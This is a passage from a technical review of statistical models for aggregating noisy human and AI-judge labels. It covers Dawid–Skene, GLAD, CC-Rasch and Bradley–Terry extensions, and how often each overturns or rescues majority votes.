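The majority label survives, however, on the answer that only Chloe called safe. Ana and Ben often miss harm but rarely raise false alarms. A "safe" label from either of them only cuts the odds of harm to 44% of what they were (0.4/0.9), while a "harmful" label multiplies them by 6 (0.6/0.1). The two can therefore be easier to overrule when they agree on "safe" than when they agree on "harmful".

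Over the next three rounds, the probability that the answer only Chloe flagged is harmful rises to 0.79, 0.86 and 0.91. This rise is partly circular. That answer was the only evidence that Chloe raises false alarms, so as its probability of harm rises, her estimated false-alarm rate falls from 5% to below 2%, which raises the probability further. Thirty answers are too few to justify such confidence. A prior, an assumption about plausible error rates that the model combines with the data, can limit the effect.

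### A simpler model of careless annotators

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues built for paid online labeling, replaces the confusion table with a simpler account of behavior. On each item, annotator j either tries, with probability θ_j, and gives the correct label, or "spams" and draws a label from a personal set of habits that ignores the item. If the habit is to choose label t with probability ξ_j(t), the chance of a correct label on an item whose true label is t is

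θ_j + (1 − θ_j) ξ_j(t)

An annotator who pays attention to 60% of items and clicks "safe" on the rest correctly labels every safe answer and 60% of the harmful ones.

Hovy and colleagues deliberately kept the model small because, they argue, a model with too many parameters and no answer key can fit coincidences in the data. As a result, MACE treats all mistakes as inattention. A careful annotator might label normal posts correctly but call half of all hateful posts merely "offensive". A confusion table can record this pattern, but MACE can only represent those mistakes as a habit of choosing "offensive", which would also show up on normal posts.

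Hovy and colleagues tested MACE's competence estimates on three language datasets with expert labels. When they fitted the model with EM alone, the estimated θ correlated with annotators' true accuracy at 0.87 and 0.88 on two datasets, but at only 0.44 on the third, where nearly all annotators were right almost all the time. With priors that favored annotators who either nearly always try or hardly ever do, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.91 on all three. An annotator's average agreement with other annotators, the kind of measure a consensus filter uses to remove people, correlated with true accuracy at only 0.73 to 0.81.

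Priors also have a theoretical justification. Berend and Kontorovich show that when annotators' accuracies are unknown, a single best voting rule exists if one assumes how those accuracies are distributed, but not otherwise.

### Adding item difficulty

Dawid–Skene treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult, so an annotator who receives harder items looks less competent. Estimating true labels and annotators together doesn't prevent this, although Huang and colleagues argue that it does. If two labels are equally probable for an item, the M-step counts either choice as half right and half wrong, so many such items pull an annotator's estimated accuracy toward 50%.

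Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) to separate the two. For items with two possible labels, it sets

log odds of a correct label = ability × easiness

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when easiness is 1, but 62% when it is 0.25. An ability of 0 means guessing, and a negative ability means the annotator tends to give the wrong label. GLAD estimates abilities and easiness with EM, and developers can hold fixed the labels of any items whose answers they know. In one simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene.

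In GLAD, an item's difficulty affects how much a mistake on it lowers an annotator's estimated ability, but once the abilities are fixed, difficulty does not affect which label wins the vote. Each vote's weight is the annotator's ability times the item's easiness, which is the same for every vote on that item. If both labels start out equally likely, a harder item only moves the final probability closer to 50%.

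Item response models from educational testing handle difficulty differently, as Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. The simplest one, the Rasch model, subtracts difficulty from ability:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Under this model, an item's difficulty can change which side wins a vote. Suppose four annotators with an ability of 1 oppose one with an ability of 3. On an item with difficulty 0, the four win with a combined weight of 4 against 3. On an item with difficulty 1, the four are guessing and have no weight, so the lone annotator wins with a weight of 2. On harder items, the weaker annotators are more likely to be wrong than right, as people are when an answer misleads them.

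In practice, the model has to infer the difficulty from the same five votes. If its prior is that half of all items have difficulty 1 and half have difficulty 0, the probability that the lone annotator is right is 74%. If the prior share of items with difficulty 1 is only a tenth, the probability is 44%. With so few labels per item, the prior can determine whether the model overturns the majority.

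Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combined item difficulty with separate accuracies for the two classes. Sensitivity is an annotator's accuracy on positive items, such as harmful answers, and specificity is accuracy on negative ones. In their fullest model, the probability of a correct label is

λ + (1 − λ) σ(δ(α − β))

where α is the annotator's sensitivity or specificity on the log-odds scale, β is the item's difficulty, δ is how sharply the item separates strong annotators from weak ones, and λ is the chance of guessing correctly. Dawid–Skene for two labels is the special case without the three item terms. The model is Bayesian: every unknown has a prior, and the result is a range of plausible values instead of one best estimate.

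To rule out the reversed solution, in which good annotators look bad and the true labels are flipped, Han and colleagues require each annotator's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the labels are useless. For example, an annotator with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity marks 40% of items positive whatever their true label. When the sum is below 1, the annotator is more likely to mark a negative item positive than a positive one. The requirement also prevents the model from representing the occasional annotator who really does have the labels backwards.

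To check how well the models fit real labels, Han and colleagues used data from five dentists who had each judged about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. They generated artificial votes from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones. Dawid–Skene reproduced how often each dentist saw decay, but it predicted too many close votes and too little agreement. Adding item difficulty to the model fixed this. On a second dataset, in which online workers judged whether one sentence implied another, none of the models reproduced the vote splits well.

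### When competence depends on the class

Harmful answers are usually rare, so a single accuracy score per annotator is misleading. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful. Dana spots 95% of them but correctly labels only 60% of the harmless answers as harmless. Eli spots 40% of the harmful answers and correctly labels 95% of the harmless ones. Dana's overall accuracy is 61% and Eli's is 94%, so a filter based on overall accuracy would keep Eli and remove Dana, who catches more than twice as many of the harmful answers.

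For an annotator with sensitivity s and specificity c, a "harmful" label multiplies the odds of harm by s/(1 − c), and a "safe" label multiplies them by (1 − s)/c. Dana's "harmful" label multiplies the odds by only 2.4, because she applies it freely, but her "safe" label divides them by 12. Eli's "harmful" label multiplies the odds by 8, while his "safe" label lowers them by only about a third. Dana is most useful for ruling harm out and Eli for confirming it, a difference that a single weight per annotator can't represent.

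GLAD has this limitation. Singer and colleagues prove that it forces each annotator's sensitivity and specificity on an item to be equal. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, using one accuracy per annotator gives Ana and Ben 80% and Chloe 93%. With those accuracies and the same class frequency, the answer that only Chloe flagged has a 30% probability of harm after the first round, instead of 64%, so the majority label stands.

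Singer and colleagues' own model, Class-Conditional Rasch (CC-Rasch), gives each annotator a separate ability, and each item a separate difficulty, for every class k:

P(correct, if the true class is k) = σ(ability for k − difficulty for k)

CC-Rasch gives each annotator a separate ability for each class, so it can distinguish people who are good at labeling the common class, the rare class, both or neither. Each ability is the class average plus a personal deviation, which a prior pulls toward zero. Difficulties have the same structure. The model is fitted with EM, and in Singer and colleagues' tests it had higher average minority recall than Dawid–Skene. With more than two classes, CC-Rasch spreads an annotator's errors evenly over the wrong labels, so unlike Dawid–Skene it cannot learn that someone confuses two particular classes. Wullschleger and colleagues propose a related model that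 includes a table of these confusions.

Even accurate confusion tables do not ensure that a model finds rare harms. In the earlier example with 20 harmful answers among 1,000, three annotators each recognized harmful answers 40% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time. If a model has learned these rates exactly and picks the most probable label for each answer, the result depends heavily on the overall rate of harm it uses.

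| Rule | "Harmful" votes needed | Harmful answers found (of 20) | Harmless answers flagged (of 980) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| Most probable label, 2% harmful | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Most probable label, 50% harmful | 1 | 16 | 266 |

With the correct frequency of 2%, the model finds less harm than a majority vote but makes fewer mistakes overall, because most answers with two "harmful" votes are harmless. MACE assumes that all labels are equally common, as in the last row, which biases it toward the rare class.

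The developer can choose a label other than the most probable one. When 2% of answers are harmful, an answer with two "harmful" votes has an 18% probability of harm. A developer who considers a missed harm five times as bad as a false alarm should flag any answer whose probability of harm is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. That threshold flags this answer, as a majority vote would. Because these three annotators are equally competent, the model weights their votes equally, and its only advantage over a simple vote is that it provides a probability.

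### What the data must contain

All these models need a record of who gave each label, which can use anonymous identifiers, and items that more than one annotator labeled. Two labels per item can be enough in principle if the pairs rotate, so that Ana and Ben label some items, Ben and Chloe label others, and Chloe and Ana label others still.

Each annotator must also label many items. The 95% annotator in the earlier example stood out because their agreement rates were 59% instead of 52%. With 100 shared items, random error could easily hide that difference, but with 10,000 it would be clear. Fewer items are enough when the other annotators are more accurate, because their labels are then stronger evidence of the correct answers.

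Rare classes raise the requirement further. An annotator who labels 500 answers, 2% of them harmful, sees about ten harmful ones. Even if the developer knew which ten they were, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The annotator's specificity could be estimated far more precisely.

Finer rating scales also leave less data for each cell of an annotator's confusion table. With K possible labels, the table has K² cells, so a five-point scale needs 25 per annotator. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) had five AI judges rate news summaries on a five-point scale. With 1,600 summaries, 25% of the cells had fewer than five observations. With 50 summaries, 86% did, and Dawid–Skene lost most of its advantage over a plain average of the judges' scores. Ahn's alternative uses only K parameters per judge, one for how closely the ratings follow quality and the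 rest for the judge's cutoffs between ratings.

Wullschleger and colleagues fitted item response models to six datasets without using the correct labels, then compared the estimated abilities and difficulties with those from models that used the correct labels. The two sets of estimates matched well on most datasets, but the abilities and difficulties became harder to recover as the models gained parameters.

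MultiPref, the preference dataset with four labels per pair, has identifiers for its 227 annotators, who each gave about 184 labels on average. Huang and colleagues scored each annotator by averaging the three correct-label entries in their confusion table. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Some were below 0.4, mainly because those annotators had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer who removed everyone with a low score would therefore remove some annotators only because they had labeled few pairs.

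HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in an item's list of labels as one annotator, with every first label assigned to "annotator 1" and so on. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The researchers take these differences as a sign that the positions carry useful information, but acknowledge that the substitution may add noise. If different people fill the same position on different items, its reliability estimate is an average over them and cannot be used to identify an annotator whose outvoted labels deserve more weight.

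## How often each method recovers correct labels that were outvoted

Researchers test these methods on items whose correct labels they know from experts or another outside source. They run each method on the annotators' labels alone and compare its output with the correct labels. Most published tests report accuracy or the recall of a rare class. Neither directly measures how many outvoted correct labels a method recovers, although that number is simple to calculate.

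### Rescued labels and overturned majorities

When a model replaces a majority label, it may rescue an item that the majority got wrong or overturn a majority that was right. Over N items,

accuracy gain over majority vote = (rescued − overturned) / N

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, recommend reporting both how many outvoted correct labels a method recovers and how many correct majority labels it overturns, because very different counts can give the same net gain. A two-point gain on 100 items could mean three recovered and one overturned, or ten recovered and eight overturned. The second result recovers more correct labels, but nearly half of the changes are mistakes.

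In the earlier example with two annotators at 60% accuracy and one at 95%, the weighted vote recovers 152 outvoted correct labels per thousand items and overturns 18 correct majorities. When there are only two possible labels, every change does one or the other, so a study that reports accuracy could reveal both numbers by also reporting how many labels each method changed. The tests on human labels described below report accuracy, recall or F1 without this count. Two studies report both numbers, but they used answers from AI models.

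He, Qiao and colleagues (2026, *Minority Sentinel*) had three AI models debate 1,754 questions. After the debates, the models were split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them (26%). A classifier trained on records of the debates then decided when to side with the outvoted model. It made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, recovering 22% of the outvoted correct answers and raising accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. An AI judge that read the debates recovered more of these answers, but it overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell below that of a plain vote.

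Ma and Zhang collected 16 answers to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from each of three models. When the most common answer was wrong, the correct one appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so in the other cases there was no outvoted correct answer to recover. They also had the models write programs to solve the questions, and replaced the most common answer if at least five of eight programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.81 wrong answers per hundred but replaced 0.67 correct ones. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.59 and replaced no correct answers, so the net gain rose.

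### Recall of the rarest class

Singer and colleagues ran the broadest recent test on human labels, using 33 datasets of images and text. They compared majority voting with Dawid–Skene, GLAD, their own CC-Rasch model and PLAT, a 2015 method for datasets with a rare class. The table shows averages over the binary datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the recall on each class, so both classes count equally even when one is rare.

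| Method | Minority recall | Balanced accuracy | Minority recall, under 5 labels per item | Balanced accuracy, under 5 labels per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 0.732 | 0.809 | 0.686 | 0.786 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.681 | 0.785 |
| GLAD | 0.720 | 0.812 | 0.524 | 0.732 |
| PLAT | 0.859 | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.792 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.815 | 0.793 |

According to the paper's text, there are 16 binary datasets, two of them with fewer than five labels per item. But the averages match those for the 22 binary datasets in the detailed results, four of which have fewer than five labels per item.

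Dawid–Skene found about 8 more of every 100 rare items than majority voting did, and CC-Rasch found about 13 more. Recall varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.27. CC-Rasch still led Dawid–Skene fairly consistently, with higher recall on 17 of the 22 datasets and lower recall on three. These datasets are not all independent, since two bird-image sets are nearly identical and three others are variants of one medical collection.

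With fewer than five labels per item, Dawid–Skene did no better than a vote. GLAD's average in that setting was low in large part because of a single dataset of search-relevance judgments, where it found only 8% of the items in the rarer class.

Some of the reported gains depend on very few items. On the three most imbalanced datasets with more than two classes, CC-Rasch's average minority recall was 7.4 points higher than Dawid–Skene's. The published figures imply that the rarest class has nine items in each of these datasets, and that the entire 7.4-point difference comes from two items in one dataset.

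### The cost in false alarms

A method with higher minority recall can do worse on the common class. On "product", a product-classification dataset with three labels per item, CC-Rasch had a minority recall of 0.825, compared with 0.640 for Dawid–Skene. But its macro F1 was 0.707, lower than Dawid–Skene's 0.843. Macro F1 is the average across classes of F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of items given a label that truly belong to that class).

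These figures, together with the size of the rare class, imply the following approximate counts per 1,000 items, of which about 122 are rare.

| Method | Rare items found | Common items labeled as rare | Correct labels in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 75 | 56 | 897 |
| GLAD | 63 | 13 | 928 |
| Dawid–Skene | 78 | 17 | 939 |
| CC-Rasch | 100 | 160 | 819 |
| PLAT | 108 | 339 | 648 |

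Dawid–Skene labels about 42 more items correctly than the majority vote, but only about three of them are rare, so minority recall reflects almost none of this improvement. CC-Rasch labels about 26 more rare items correctly than the vote but mislabels about 104 additional common items, so it must overturn more correct majorities than wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy on this dataset is still slightly higher than Dawid–Skene's, because that measure counts a mistake on a rare item about seven times as heavily as a mistake on a common one.

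Minority recall is therefore only a proxy for how often a method recovers outvoted correct labels, and sometimes a poor one. The same trade-off appears elsewhere in Singer and colleagues' results. CC-Rasch had a lower macro F1 than Dawid–Skene on all eight binary datasets where the common class was at least three times as large as the rare one. On the other 14, its macro F1 was higher on nine and lower on three.

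Moving from Dawid–Skene to CC-Rasch on "product" adds a little more than six false alarms for each extra rare item found. A developer might still accept that if the rare items are dangerous answers and experts will check everything the model flags. But a developer can also find more rare items by lowering the probability at which Dawid–Skene assigns the rare label. Singer and colleagues compared the final labels from each method, so their results do not show which method would find the most rare items for the same number of false alarms.

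On the bird images, the annotator models do better without this trade-off. The larger of the two versions has 39 labels per image, and its published figures imply 108 images. Majority voting mislabels 26 of them, Dawid–Skene 12 and CC-Rasch 9. Dawid–Skene therefore rescues 14 more labels than it wrongly overturns, and CC-Rasch rescues 17 more. GLAD, which cannot represent an annotator who is better at one class than the other, mislabels 30. On a spam dataset with 23 labels per item, by contrast, every method, including majority voting, found the same 9.7% of the rarer class.

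Singer and colleagues also generated artificial labels for 3,000 items, with one class about seven times as common as the other. A quarter of the simulated annotators were good at both classes, a quarter were bad at both, and half specialized in one. As the researchers replaced specialists in the rare class with specialists in the common one, minority recall fell for the standard methods but stayed more stable for CC-Rasch. The simulation somewhat favors CC-Rasch because the annotators' skill differs by class and the items differ in difficulty, much as the model assumes. The results reported for this test cover only recall, not false alarms.

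Singer and colleagues also tested CC-Rasch, without gold questions, against Dawid–Skene and a weighted vote, which used a growing number of gold questions to estimate annotators' accuracy. On balanced datasets, the weighted vote matched or beat CC-Rasch's minority recall, but CC-Rasch did better as one class became rarer. Singer and colleagues attribute this to how CC-Rasch treats item difficulty. However, the comparison does not rule out that CC-Rasch assigns the rare label more often, which would also raise recall.

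### Why the gain depends on the annotators

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with independent expert labels. The table shows how many points of F1 each method gained over majority voting, with the datasets ordered by how much individual annotators' accuracy varied. It includes the two-parameter version of CM-IRT, their item response model with a confusion matrix for each annotator.

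| Dataset | Labels per item | Standard deviation of annotator accuracy (points) | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE | CM-IRT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 | +7.8 | +9.4 | +10.4 | +10.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 5.6 | 17 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 15 | +3.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +3.2 |
| Textual entailment | 10.0 | 12 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
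| CIFAR10N images | 3.0 | 6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR10H images | 51.4 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gains came where annotators differed most. In the music data, the average annotator was right on 73% of the clips they labeled, while the majority vote was right on only 70%. Where annotators were about equally good, there was little basis for weighting one above another. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule. Majority voting was already right on 99% of the CIFAR10H images, so there was almost nothing to correct, and the gains on textual entailment were small enough to be chance.

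Recording particular confusions helped on the animal photographs, which include pairs of species that people easily mix up. The two models with confusion tables gained more than twice as much there as GLAD and MACE. On CIFAR10N, however, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a vote. With ten classes, each annotator's table has 100 cells, but the average annotator gave only about 200 labels.

Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some annotators' labels on the animal photographs with random ones. The models' advantage over majority voting grew as more annotators' labels were replaced. Dawid–Skene did better than the item response models when few annotators had random labels and worse when many did.

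Ahn found a similar pattern among AI judges that rated text on a scale. Across 60 random panels, Ahn's model improved more on a plain average when some judges agreed with the panel much more than others did. The rank correlation between this unevenness in agreement and the improvement was 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.61 on another. A developer can measure the unevenness without any correct labels by calculating each judge's average agreement with the other judges, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by their mean.

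A model can also estimate how annotators differ and still do no better than a plain average or majority vote. In 30 random panels with only 50 items to learn from, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three of Ahn's benchmarks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on four datasets labeled by nine AI judges. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, 77.6%, 89.5% and 92.7%, against 72.0%, 77.7%, 88.7% and 92.7% for majority voting.

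With three labels per item, a single weight per annotator rarely changes the winning label, because one annotator has to outweigh the other two combined. This may explain a result in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which trained classifiers on simulated votes. With three votes per item, classifiers trained on labels from a simple reliability-weighted vote tied with those trained on majority labels in 29 of 30 comparisons. Classifiers trained on Dawid–Skene labels won 26 of 30.

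### Earlier comparisons

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes one situation that favors Dawid–Skene and one that favors majority voting. If most annotators are spammers, they outvote the few experts, but Dawid–Skene can identify the experts and give their labels more weight. If there are two types of item and some annotators are experts in only one, Dawid–Skene may give their labels extra weight on both.

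Suppose one annotator is right on 98% of ordinary answers but guesses on drug interactions, while two others are right 70% of the time on both. If a tenth of the answers involve drug interactions, the first annotator is right 93% of the time overall and gets more weight than the other two combined. Compared with a majority vote, the weighted vote recovers 79 correct labels and loses 9 on 900 ordinary answers, but recovers about 5 and loses about 25 on 100 answers about drug interactions. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 93%, while accuracy on drug interactions falls from 70% to 50%.

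*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) compared majority voting with CrowdTruth, a method that scores each label using the disagreement among annotators. Majority voting had the highest precision on all four tasks but missed many correct labels. On one task, 98.5% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it found only 37.5% of the correct labels. CrowdTruth had higher recall and F1 on every task. The comparison somewhat favors CrowdTruth, because its cutoff was chosen to maximize F1 on the same correct labels used to score it.

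Later papers interpret the older benchmarks differently. Ahn cites Zheng and colleagues (2017) as finding that annotator models need many labels per item to estimate reliability stably, and Paun and colleagues (2018) as finding that the models tie when annotators are about equally reliable. De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd*, instead cite Paun and colleagues in support of majority voting.

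### When majority voting is already optimal

If all annotators are equally accurate, the main remaining reason to overrule a majority is that one label is much rarer than the other. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when this reason is strong enough. Suppose there are two labels and an odd number of annotators, who err independently with the same probability ϱ, below 0.5, on both classes. If ν is the share of items in one class, majority voting picks the most probable label for every item exactly when

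ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ

The narrowest possible majority leads by one vote, which multiplies the odds in favor of its label by (1 − ϱ)/ϱ. Majority voting is optimal as long as the class imbalance is too small to outweigh that vote. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the rarer class must make up more than 20% of the items for majority voting to be optimal.

Beyond this limit, the most accurate rule favors the common class. In one of Purificato and colleagues' simulations, 20% of the items belong to the rare class and three annotators are each right 70% of the time. The most accurate rule assigns the rare label only if all three vote for it. Per 1,000 items, this rule corrects the majority label on about 151 common items and overturns a correct majority on about 88 rare ones. Accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, but recall on the rare class falls from 78% to 34%. A method can thus recover many outvoted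 correct labels while missing more of the rare items, which a developer most wants to find.

Purificato and colleagues extend the condition to annotators who all share the same two error rates but are better at one class than the other. In a simulation where 10% of items are rare, annotators recognize 90% of the rare items and 60% of the common ones. Majority voting labels 68% of all items correctly, Dawid–Skene 83%, and the best possible rule, which uses the exact error rates, 91.5%.

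On real data, their benchmark gives every annotator the same average error rates, so matching it does not show that annotator modeling can't help. On the product-classification data, majority voting matched the benchmark at 90.5% accuracy, but Dawid–Skene reached 94.0% by estimating each annotator's error rates separately. Some of their other results for annotator models look unreliable. They report 50.2% accuracy for Dawid–Skene on film-review sentiment, which is no better than guessing, whereas Singer and colleagues and Wullschleger and colleagues both measured an F1 of about 0.915 on that task.

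Majority voting also needs more good annotators than an ideal weighted vote does. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, give conditions under which majority voting's error rate approaches zero as the crowd grows. If good annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the rest might always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be good. If the rest are right at least 40% of the time, just over a quarter is enough. An ideal weighted vote can succeed with fewer because it can also use the labels of people who are reliably wrong.

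In paired comparisons, a developer can randomize which answer appears first, so that "first is better" and "second is better" are about equally common. A model then can't use class frequency to overrule annotators, so it has to find real differences in competence to improve on a majority vote.

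## Estimating competence from paired comparisons

The Dawid–Skene model treats "the first answer is better" as a label like any other and ignores how much better the answer is. Misjudging two nearly equal answers is weaker evidence of an annotator's incompetence than preferring a dangerous answer to a clear warning. Several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model account for this difference by estimating each annotator's competence along with a score for each answer.

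### Two ways to add competence

Let d = r_A − r_B be the gap between two answers' scores. Plain Bradley–Terry gives every annotator the same chance, σ(d), of preferring A. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, in which annotator k sometimes reports the reverse of the preference that the scores would produce:

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k) σ(−d)

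An η of 1 gives plain Bradley–Terry, 0.5 means random choices, and 0 means that the annotator always reports the reverse.

The alternative is to multiply the gap by the annotator's competence:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k d)

Here β is 1 for a good annotator, 0 for a random one and negative for one who tends to reverse the correct order. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this form by assuming that annotators perceive each item's score with random noise, and that a higher β means less noise. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, call it the Boltzmann-rational model.

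The table compares the two forms on a close pair (d = 0.5) and a clear one (d = 4), with A the better answer in both.

| Annotator | Crowd-BT, close pair | Scaled form, close pair | Crowd-BT, clear pair | Scaled form, clear pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good (η = 1, β = 1) | 62% | 62% | 98% | 98% |
| Mediocre (η = 0.8, β = 0.6) | 57% | 57% | 79% | 92% |
| Random (η = 0.5, β = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
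| Inverting (η = 0, β = −1) | 38% | 38% | 2% | 2% |

The forms differ only for the mediocre annotator on the clear pair. Under Crowd-BT, this person's chance of choosing the better answer never exceeds 80%, however far apart the scores are. That fits someone who follows the scores 60% of the time and clicks at random otherwise. Under the scaled form, the chance approaches 100% as the gap between the scores widens, which fits someone who reads everything but misses fine differences. The scaled form therefore penalizes an annotator more for a mistake on an obvious pair.

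As in a weighted vote on labels, one annotator can outweigh two. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Each vote in the scaled form then shifts the log odds by 2β. If two annotators with β = 0.3 choose B and one with β = 1 chooses A, the totals are 1.2 for B and 2 for A, so A is the better answer with probability σ(0.8), or 69%.

Neither form needs a term for severity, because a constant shift in an annotator's standards affects both answers equally. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses both forms as baselines, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry that estimates each rater's quality.

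### Learning scores and competences together

As with Dawid–Skene, the developer can alternate between estimating the scores from the annotators' choices and estimating each annotator's competence from how well their choices match the scores.

A developer can estimate annotators' competence even if no two of them judge the same pair, as long as they judge some of the same items. For *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) asked 4,091 annotators which of two photographed people was older. Each of the 250,249 pairs had only one annotator, but each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons. A photograph's score therefore reflects many people's choices, and the developer can compare any one annotator's choices with the scores.

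Preference datasets often lack this link, because an answer to the ibuprofen question may appear in only one pair. The developer then needs several annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, or a reward model that connects the scores of different answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model with annotators who may label entirely separate sets of pairs.

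An item that has won all its comparisons causes a different problem, because the fit keeps improving as its score rises toward infinity. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

The scaled form also has no natural unit. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so β = 1 has no meaning until the developer fixes a scale. Shejole and colleagues set the average score to 0 and the scores' root-mean-square to 1, then adjust the competences to match. Crowd-BT does not have this problem, because η is a probability.

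Like label models, both forms also have a reversed solution. If a developer reverses all the scores and replaces every β with −β, or every η with 1 − η, the model fits equally well. Hosseini and colleagues rule out this solution by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber those who invert their answers. In simulations where this assumption held, their method found the right direction for the scores about 99% of the time.

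Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators to show what happens when the assumption fails. Ten annotators judged each of 400 pairs drawn from 100 items. The table shows the percentage of all item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average η | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from η = 1 for everyone | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.91 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
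| 0.67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |

Without gold questions, Crowd-BT learned the ranking almost exactly backwards when the average annotator was wrong two times out of three. Five gold questions per annotator were enough to correct it. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without experts could use pairs on which more than ten annotators voted and at least 90% agreed as gold questions. Those pairs would not help if the annotators agreed because they shared a mistake.

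### Biases toward a position or a kind of answer

A single competence parameter per annotator cannot represent someone who favors whatever appears on the left of the screen. If positions are random, a person who always clicks left picks the higher-scored item about half the time. Crowd-BT then estimates their η near 0.5 and gives their choices almost no weight.

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, built FactorBT to separate such habits from judgments of quality. With screen position as the only irrelevant feature, the model is

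P(k prefers A to B) = a_k σ(d) + (1 − a_k) σ(b_k x)

where a_k is how often the annotator follows the scores, x is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_k is the strength of the annotator's preference for the left. Suppose A is worse by 1, and an annotator follows the scores 70% of the time and otherwise picks the left answer 90% of the time. This person prefers A 46% of the time when it is on the left and 22% when it is on the right. FactorBT can attribute the difference to position and still learn from the rest of the person's judgments.

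Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on Chen and colleagues' data, in which annotators chose the harder of two text passages. They added artificial annotators who always chose the first passage, up to the number of real annotators. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. The results were less clear on comparisons of search pages, where some artificial annotators always chose the left page and others always chose the one from Yandex. Crowd-BT looked more stable there, although it doesn't model biases, and Bugakova and colleagues do not explain why.

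BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons) represents an annotator's tendency to favor a group of items. It adds a personal bonus, θ_k, to the score of every item in the group:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(d + θ_k g)

Here g is 1 if only A belongs to the group, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The group might be photographs of men or, in preference data, answers written in a confident tone. If a cautious answer's quality is 1 higher than a confident one's, an unbiased annotator prefers the confident answer 27% of the time, while an annotator who gives confident answers a bonus of 1.5 prefers it 62% of the time.

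BARP cannot identify a bias that all annotators share. If every annotator gives confident answers the same bonus of 1.5, the developer can add 1.5 to the score of every confident answer, set all the bonuses to zero and get the same probabilities. The developer can still use the model to find annotators who favor confident answers more than their colleagues do. To remove a shared preference, the developer needs an outside assumption, such as that confident and cautious answers are equally good on average. A shared position bias is easier to remove, because the same answer can appear on the left in some comparisons and on the right in others.

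### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues fit the scaled form with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. Its hidden quantities are Pólya–Gamma variables, one per comparison, rather than the true labels as in Dawid–Skene. These variables have no meaning of their own, but introducing them replaces the logistic curve with a quadratic that is easier to maximize.

For comparison i, let d_i be the score of the answer that the annotator chose minus the score of the other, and let u_i = βd_i. The E-step calculates the expected value of the auxiliary quantity:

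κ_i = tanh(u_i / 2) / (2u_i)

This is 1/4 when u_i is zero and shrinks as the gap widens. The M-step alternates between the scores, which it finds by solving a set of linear equations, and the competences, which have a direct formula:

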